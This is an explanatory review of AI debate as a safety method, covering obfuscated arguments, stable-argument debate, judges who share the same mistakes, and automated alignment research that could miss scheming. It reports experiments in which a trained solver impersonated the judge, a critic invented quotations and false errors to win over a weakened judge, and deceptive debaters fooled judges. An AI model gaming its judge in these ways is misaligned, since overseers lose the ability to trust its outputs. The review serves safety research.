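Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number used as a code-breaking challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A debater who claims that it is prime can say that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that one of these statements is false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to find the factors. A judge might become suspicious because this argument looks odd, unlike the false physics arguments.

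The honest opponent can only say that a long, flawed argument probably has a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound one. If the judge accepts this objection, critics can defeat true answers, but if the judge rejects it, false answers can win. In the sound arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater, but in the technology debates, people who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time.

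Barnes and Christiano describe a debater who knows the answer is false, but an honest debater can also make an argument whose flaw an opponent cannot find. A mathematician may present a flawed proof in good faith while a colleague who doubts the theorem cannot find the bad step, and mathematicians have accepted some flawed proofs for years.

An honest expert who is right can also be unable to show it. A radiologist who has seen thousands of growths may recognise a tumour and have good reason to be 90% sure. Barnes and Christiano think such cases are much more common than ones where the expert can write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The radiologist can write an argument to replace the intuition, but it may be as long and as hard to check as a flawed one.

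### Making the other side find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the critic, Bob, does not have to locate the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If Alice's argument has a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give low estimates to many of its parts, and Alice cannot show which estimate is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against false arguments without using much more computation than Alice.

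The drawback is that some true arguments lose too. Suppose an argument has 20 independent steps that must all hold. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is 82% likely, but if each is 95% likely, the conclusion is only 36% likely. Bob can therefore defeat the argument by lowering each estimate by four percentage points, and Alice may be unable to prove his estimates wrong. To win reliably, Alice needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds despite small changes in these probabilities. An argument that a program works might be stable if many overlapping tests support it. Their first definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which a later version corrected.

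The proof also assumes that the judge answers the final questions correctly, so this form of debate protects against hidden flaws but not against a judge's misconceptions.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small language models to debate in this way about long reading passages. The model in Bob's role stayed at about 60% accuracy, and the model in Alice's role often produced parts that had little to do with the original claim. Training failed before obfuscation could become an issue, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method prevents it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for a trial with human participants.

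### Mistakes that judges share

Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, warns that systematic human bias can defeat a safety argument whatever the rules of debate. A debate is a shortcut for an enormous discussion in which people judge every argument and counterargument. If people would reach the wrong answer in the full discussion, they would also reach it in a debate that reproduced the discussion's result perfectly.

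Irving thinks better rules might tolerate some kinds of systematic error. One possible rule lets the critic overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1%, without proving the judge wrong. If both debaters play perfectly, the other side can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of mistakes of that size.

It is hard to say which set of questions the 1% should apply to. A judge may be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer most debates towards those questions. The rule might also be too strict. If the critic can choose which answers to overrule after hearing the topic, every question that bears on a narrow topic might fit within the 1%, and no argument could win. Developers would also have to estimate how often judges are wrong about questions whose answers nobody knows.

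In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the worry about shared mistakes to AI systems that do safety research. They argue that even if these systems are not scheming (covertly pursuing hidden aims), their research could convince people that the next model is safe when it is not.

In their example, an AI system writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the developers start out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and it has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results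 as a safe one. Taking that possibility into account, the chance of scheming is about 9%. Developers who treat the papers as independent would therefore underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about 90, even if every paper is honest and carefully done.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share more mistakes than human research, because copies of one model have the same training. Training on human approval would also leave mostly errors that reviewers tend to miss. Later experiments expose such errors in many fields, but here the test might be the release of a dangerous system.

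Splitting the work into smaller questions may not remove the problem, because experts could honestly disagree about some of those too, such as how well the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to the next real one. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they add that existing methods have no satisfactory way to recombine answers that are uncertain for the same reasons.

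### Training against a fallible judge

A judge's weaknesses matter more once a model trains on the judge's verdicts, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic kept a weaker AI judge reliable for longer. Without a critic, the model that solved the problems learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

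The critic also learned to win rather than to inform. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but later it seldom did. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. A critic instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply raised its accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. A reply made no difference with the normal judge.

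They also ran an experiment closer to the position of a sincere expert, using the right answers to decide when to reward a critic. The critic learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A model may therefore learn to tell who is right and still struggle to persuade a weaker judge.

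Two simpler remedies failed. Numbering the steps in the solutions lowered the solver's peak accuracy and did not stop the later decline. Having the judge compare two solutions without a critic made the solver exploit the judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

Accepting a wrong answer is usually a worse mistake in training than rejecting a right one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the helpful critics reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right solutions about as often as before, so they had become better at detecting wrong solutions rather than more sceptical of all solutions.

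### Would deceivers be harder to judge?

Novices' accuracy in judging between honest experts might be an upper limit on their accuracy when one expert is deceptive. A deceiver can make the same case as an honestly mistaken expert, or choose a more convincing one. A capable deceiver should therefore fool a judge at least as often as an honestly mistaken expert would on the same question and against the same opponent.

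The limit does not apply when comparing average scores on different sets of questions, because sincere disputes tend to be about harder questions. Current models may also be less convincing than an ideal deceiver, since they argue less persuasively against their usual opinions.

The main reply is that developers can train AI debaters and impose rules on them that no court could impose on an expert witness. For example, Barnes and Christiano let a debater question an earlier version of the opponent, from the time of a given statement, about what that statement meant. The opponent could then no longer make a vague claim and choose a convenient meaning later. With an AI debater, the earlier version can be a saved copy. In the human trials, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answered instead.

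Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring so that debaters do best by stating their real probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever was closer to the outcome, the second debater wins 98% of the time by exaggerating.

Training can also push debaters towards the truth, making them easier to judge, but only where the truth is the most convincing thing to say. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training made it about as accurate as a solver without that instruction, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. But when they instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them.

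The reply gives a reason to test better rules, but it does not show that people would judge well under them. AI debaters may even be harder to judge than human experts, because they can learn one judge's weaknesses over thousands of training debates.

### Design suggestions and their tests

The table lists the main suggestions and what tests of them have found.

| Suggestion | Tested with | Result |
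|---|---|---|
| Let judges see verified quotations | Human judges who had not read the text | 84% right, compared with 74% after hearing one adviser |
| Combine several judges' votes | Human judges' existing verdicts | 62.5% right, but usually wrong where most judges shared a false belief |
| Add a critic | AI judges | Helped in three of five pairings and slowed the exploitation of a judge in training |
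| Limit the critic's length | An AI judge in training | Stopped the critic from winning almost every time |
| Let the solver reply | AI judges | Helped a weakened judge in training, but otherwise made little difference |
| Screen judges for careful reasoning | Human judges | Barnes and Christiano adopted it but did not report how much it helped |
| Question a saved copy of a debater | Human debaters, with teammates as the copies | In use, but with no measured benefit |
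| Have the critic estimate probabilities | Small AI models | Training failed |
| Let the critic overrule the judge on a few questions | Nobody so far | Only a theoretical proposal |

Developers should also measure judges' accuracy separately for each kind of question, because an average of 60% may include some kinds on which judges do worse than chance. Testing 100 independent judgments on one kind of question would usually reveal this, because judges who are right only 40% of the time would score above 50% in just 2% of such tests. Adding judges to a vote is worthwhile only on the kinds of question where they do better than chance.

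Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, but caution that the results may not carry over to other fields. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have studied human judgment surprisingly little, although training depends on it at every stage.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends checking in advance that the critic recognises mistakes better than the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. This advice still needs to be tested on new pairs of models.

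Advisers should also record their answers before they confer, because looking together for the source of their disagreement can lead them to agree on a wrong answer. A supervisor could then see that they had disagreed at first and ask another expert, although nobody has measured how much this would help.

For research that depends on judgment, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing non-experts on tasks that specialists can check, including tasks where several pieces of evidence share hidden assumptions. Researchers could give some participants a list of those assumptions and measure whether it makes their final estimates more accurate.
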